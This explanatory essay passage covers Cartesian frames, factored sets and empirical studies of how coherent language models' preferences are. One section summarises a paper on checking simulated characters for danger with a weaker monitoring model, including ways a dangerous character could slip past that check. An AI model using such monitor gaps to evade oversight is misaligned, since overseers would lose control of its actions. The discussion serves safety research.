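The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral, and it can prevent the world from being hot, but it controls nothing. Every definition applies to the atmosphere as well as it does to the woman with the umbrella, even though Shah thinks we shouldn't model the atmosphere as an agent. Using a frame means assuming that its agent can choose freely, so frames don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. Shah tells readers not to expect a result that shows how to find agents inside a neural network.

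He still likes the theory. Researchers had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent, and he thinks frames finally let them compare different lines precisely. He reconstructed convincing arguments for many of the theorems without reading the proofs, which he considers a good sign. The general definition of a subagent was an exception, and he left it out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive.

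Frames address only part of the problem of embedded agency. Emmy also has to reason about the world around her, and a table of her options doesn't describe how. Garrabrant considered uncertainty about mathematics and logic a major open problem for the theory. Someone who doesn't know whether a large number is prime has to consider both possibilities, but the wrong answer isn't true in any possible world.

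### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant's next theory, finite factored sets, also aims to recover time from structure, but without an agent. A factorization of a finite set of worlds is a list of variables, called factors, such that each combination of their values picks out exactly one world. For example, in any frame, the set of all pairs of an option and an environment state has two factors, the option and the state. A factored set can have any number of factors, and none of them has to represent an agent's choice.

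The four worlds in the umbrella table have several factorizations. One uses the weather and whether the woman has an umbrella. Another uses the weather and whether her equipment suits it, since these two facts also identify the world.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. In the second factorization, the weather comes before the umbrella because the weather's history contains only the weather, while the umbrella's history contains both factors. In the first factorization, neither comes before the other.

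Data can help us choose between them. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days, and the woman's equipment suits the weather 90 percent of the time, whether or not it rains. Then she has an umbrella on 90 percent of rainy days and 10 percent of dry ones. The weather is independent of whether her equipment suits it, but not of whether she has an umbrella. This pattern fits the second factorization, so unless it is a coincidence, we can infer that the weather comes first. A standard causal analysis of the weather and the umbrella alone would find that they are correlated but couldn't tell which came first.

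The inference relies on a theorem that the histories of two variables share no factor exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Factored space models develop this approach for variables at different levels of description, such as the average temperature of a room and the temperature at each point in it. The average is an exact function of the point temperatures, and causal graphs handle such relationships badly.

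### Do frames help to make simulated agents safe?

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) applies Cartesian frames to language models. It treats a language model as a simulator that can simulate many characters, some of which may pursue goals. A powerful enough model might simulate a character that is dangerous to people. To represent several characters at once, the paper replaces the frame's two-dimensional table with an array that has one dimension for each agent.

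The paper then argues that it might be impossible to prove such characters safe by inspecting their design. Suppose one agent creates another that acts only when it can prove that the action serves their shared goal. Before relying on its creation, the first agent wants to know that whatever the second proves is true. If both reason from the same axioms, the first would have to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove this about itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

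This argument doesn't depend on frames, since it concerns what a formal system can prove. Marks restates the conclusion as a claim about what the first agent can ensure, but doesn't use any theorem about frames. The notation is also a problem, because the paper defines what one agent can ensure by combining its action with the environment alone, although the resulting world depends on the other agents too. Garrabrant's theory avoids this by treating the other agents as part of the environment, as in Alice's frame for the button.

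The obstacle also does not rule out all trust. An agent can sometimes prove that a system with weaker axioms than its own is reliable, so it could trust a creation that used those axioms. However, each generation would then have to reason from weaker axioms than the one before.

Marks proposes an informal check instead. Before a powerful model responds to a prompt, a weaker model, perhaps one like GPT-4, simulates the response, and a character inside the weaker model judges whether it is safe. The powerful model runs only if the character approves. Marks compares this to imagining how a friend would react to a present before buying it. The weaker model is supposed to be too limited to simulate anything dangerous.

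This check doesn't use frames either, and the paper doesn't test it. Marks acknowledges that the weaker model may misrepresent a more complex character, and that a character's behaviour may change abruptly when a more powerful model simulates it, either of which could let a dangerous character pass.

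## How coherent are current AI systems?

We have to measure how coherent a real AI system is, because we can't deduce it from any of these theories. Most of the measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern large language models, and researchers usually begin by asking a model to choose between two options many times.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event.

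They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these frequencies. In their model, the utility of an event x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two events have averages 0.6 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 73 percent of the time.

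The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately, and larger models also produced fewer cycles. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models did so in less than 1 percent. These models are close to coherent in the approximate sense, but they could still have many violations. With 500 events, there are about 20.7 million sets of three, so a 1 percent rate would mean about 207,000 cycles.

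Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the utility they fitted to each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This is relevant to the independence axiom, but an average gap doesn't show whether the errors have a pattern. A model would be violating independence systematically if it preferred a coin flip to both of its outcomes, as Alice and Bob do, but it would only be imprecise if its errors went in all directions.

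The models' answers matched their fitted utilities less closely on open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. On these questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

The study's evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively, and they treat this as a sign of growing completeness. But a model that may answer only "A" or "B" has to pick one even if it has no preference.

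### Order, wording and context

One reader who tested GPT-4o mini by hand found that the order of the options strongly affected its answer to every question. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders to account for this. They argue that always answering "A" indicates indifference, as when a person might tick the first box because the choice doesn't matter to them.

That reading is possible, but averaging hides the alternatives. A model scores 50 percent on every pair if it always picks the first option or chooses at random, and it might also do so if it can't rank the two options.

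*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the same mixture of consistent rankings and position effects when models chose between portfolios. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen 3 model to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models, but Gemma 4 scored zero on a test of whether it treated two identical portfolios alike. Models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change how the first two compare. This condition differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

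Models answer moral questions less consistently. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral vignettes each, covering six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 sets. The model also chose decisively in only 8 of those 36, with a probability of at least 90 percent for each pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking.

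These models were sometimes inconsistent even within a single context. Each set held the severity and the order fixed, and 24 sets still fitted no ranking.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the setting in which it is deployed. Whether such a change counts as incoherence depends on whether the context gives a reason for it. A person might sensibly rank honesty above kindness when the stakes are high and below it when they are low. It is harder to think of a reason for a ranking to depend on which option was presented first.

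### One noisy ordering or several?

A few cycles could result from noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair among 50 items, deciding which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life.

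If each option has one score and the same kind of random noise affects every score, the choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity:

P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C))

whenever both probabilities on the right are at least one half. For example, if a model picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Chawla and colleagues found more violations than noise would explain for nearly every model and task, and the violations remained when they held the wording and the order fixed.

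Some of these violations are consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' model, which lets some events have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A has an average utility of 1.5 and a variance of 4, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and almost no variance. The model would choose A over B about 60 percent of the time and B over C nearly always, but A over C only 77 percent of the time. These probabilities violate the inequality even though the average utilities rank A above B and B above C. But the model can't produce a cycle in which each option is chosen over the next more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favours sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

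One proposal is that a language model contains several consistent preference orderings and draws one at random for each answer. For example, a model that used each of the three pizza rankings a third of the time would reproduce the cyclic customer's pattern, making each of her three choices two times out of three. Unlike the members of Wentworth's committee, the orderings have no veto, so the arrangement is closer to linear pooling, where one randomly chosen member decides.

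The count of orderings is the exponential of the entropy of a set of fitted weights. Two equally common orderings give a count of 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.4. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had a count of 1.0 and DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.9. On jokes, Gemma's count was 3.1.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that training on text by millions of people with incompatible values could leave a model with many perspectives. But OLMo 3 7B had a count of 4.9 orderings on factual questions about city populations, where differences in values should be irrelevant, so at least some of the orderings may be different ways of guessing. Their method also becomes less reliable at around five orderings. They claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings, and make no claim about mechanisms inside the network.

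### Do errors become more random as tasks get longer?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied inconsistency in a different way. They gave models tasks with a known right answer, usually collected at least 30 attempts at each, and split the error into a consistent part and a random part. For numerical answers the split is

error = bias² + variance

and they called the share due to variance the model's incoherence. Suppose three models estimate the length of a shelf that is 100 centimetres long.

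| Answers, equally often | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 or 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 98 or 102 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The random share of the error rose with the length of the model's reasoning, and in programming with the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but a larger share of their error was random. Another critic of the paper suggested an explanation unrelated to the models, that a short argument may be able to support fewer of the possible answers than a long one.

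Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that in most of the experiments the random share of error stayed the same or fell as models grew. He also thought the word "incoherence" was misleading. The third shelf model is the most accurate but has the highest incoherence score, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. A reply from the paper's side accepted some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. A later version of *The Hot Mess of AI* replaces "incoherence", the term used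 in the conference abstract, with "error-incoherence".

This measure is largely separate from VNM coherence. A customer who always gives the same cyclic answers about pizza has no variance. Alice and Bob follow an exact rule when they draw lots between Atlanta and Boston, but their destination varies from draw to draw.

Still, random errors matter for safety if a single lapse can do lasting harm. In a test with o4-mini, averaging attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number, so 32 attempts left about 1/32 of it. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

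### Adding a dollar to the egg

None of these studies separates incomplete preferences from indifference. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) explains that it isn't obvious how to do this from choices, since a person who is indifferent and a person who can't decide may make the same choices.

The usual test for indifference is to add a dollar to the Fabergé egg. Someone who was indifferent between the egg and the wedding album would then choose the egg. If the dollar doesn't settle the choice, philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening.

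If an agent's choices are noisy, one comparison isn't enough, because the effect of a dollar may be too small to detect. The experimenter also has to check whether the dollar affects the agent's choice between two eggs. The percentages below are for the first option in each column.

| Agent | Egg or album | Egg plus $1, or egg | Egg plus $1, or album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 100% | 100% |
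| Equal average utilities, but noisy | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Unable to rank egg and album | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option shown | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The third agent always takes an extra dollar when everything else is equal, but adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make the agent more likely to choose it over the album. This pattern violates strong stochastic transitivity, so some of the violations Chawla and colleagues found could come from incomplete preferences.

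It could also come from an agent that switches between complete rankings, for example by caring about money on some occasions and sentiment on others. To tell these apart, an experimenter could ask for two choices in the same reply: egg plus a dollar or album, and album plus a dollar or egg. An agent using a single ranking that values money would never choose the item without the dollar both times, because that would mean ranking the album above the egg and the egg above the album. An agent that can't rank them and picks at random would do so a quarter of the time. This assumes that the switching agent keeps one ranking for the whole reply, and that the other agent doesn't adjust its second choice to fit its first.

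In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked people to choose between monetary gambles and paid them according to preferences estimated from their choices rather than the choices themselves. They found incomplete preferences, as distinct from indifference, in 39 percent of subjects.

No one appears to have run the full test on a language model's own preferences. The shutdown experiments trained agents to choose at random between run lengths, rather than looking for gaps left by ordinary training. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) came closest in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' events and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes up to the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. They had the model compare every step with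 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, and counted the cases in which its preference for the ladder event never fell as the event improved.

According to MINT's project website, *Incoherent Values?*, models agreed with the intended order 97.3 percent of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder. When they compared each step with a fixed alternative, they went up the ladder without ever becoming less likely to choose the next step in only 59.5 percent of sequences. For instance, GLM-4.5 twice became less likely to choose human happiness over saving an alligator's life when the amount of happiness increased.

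| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1 percent, and the base version of GLM-4.5, before the training that turns it into an assistant, scored lowest, at 10.1 percent.

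The standard is strict, since one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. But Ajayi and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which should remove most of the random variation between repeated answers. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain so many dips.

However, their score can't detect incomplete preferences. A model that chose the ladder event exactly half the time at all seven steps would ignore every improvement but still pass, because its preference never falls. The underlying win rates might reveal such cases if one took the pairs where a model is close to 50 percent and checked whether the next step up changes anything. The steps would have to be small, because a large enough improvement can settle a choice that an extra dollar would not.

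A simpler approach would be to let models answer that they have no preference. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that this would work. They described other people's incomplete preferences to four models and asked questions that the descriptions didn't always answer. When two bundles of goods couldn't be ranked item by item, the models nearly always favoured the bundle with the single best item, even against a bundle of 20. In questions about individual items, a "not enough information" option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize when the description left the answer open, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 started choosing that option when the answer did follow from the description.

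### How much could a bookmaker take?

A count of cycles treats a serious inconsistency the same as a trivial one. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed a finer measure for beliefs, based on how much a bookmaker could be sure of winning from someone, relative to the size of the bets.

It builds on the standard betting definition of coherence, which *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) sets out. Giving an event probability p means being willing to pay p × s for a ticket that pays s if the event happens, and to sell the ticket at the same price. A set of probabilities is coherent if no combination of such bets guarantees a loss.

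Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.5. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each for a total of $1.10, and each ticket pays $1 if it wins. Exactly one will win, so she is certain to lose 10 cents. The tickets have a combined face value of $2, so her rate of loss is 5 percent. If she lowers her probability of rain to 0.51, the rate falls to 0.5 percent, and it reaches zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. Larger tickets increase the loss but not the rate.

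The same idea can be applied to preferences to measure how incoherent they are. Suppose the person whose preferences put a thousand jobs in one cycle would pay $1 for each swap, and each job is worth about $50,000. A trader who takes her once around the cycle earns $1,000, which is 2 percent of the value of one job, or 0.002 percent of the value of all thousand jobs. The result depends heavily on which denominator is used and on how many times she would go around before she noticed.

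To calculate such a rate for a language model, researchers would need to know how much the model would pay for each swap. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) goes part of the way by testing whether a model's numerical judgments fit one stable utility measured in dollars, but those judgments were about what a described person would want, not about the model's own choices. No one seems to have published a rate of sure loss for a model's own preferences.

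The measure also covers only the departures from expected utility theory that a bookmaker can exploit. Petersen's agent avoids every sure loss it could have foreseen, and Alice and Bob refuse the broker's second trade. In those cases, Petersen's agent and the pair would each have a rate of zero, like a perfect expected utility maximizer.
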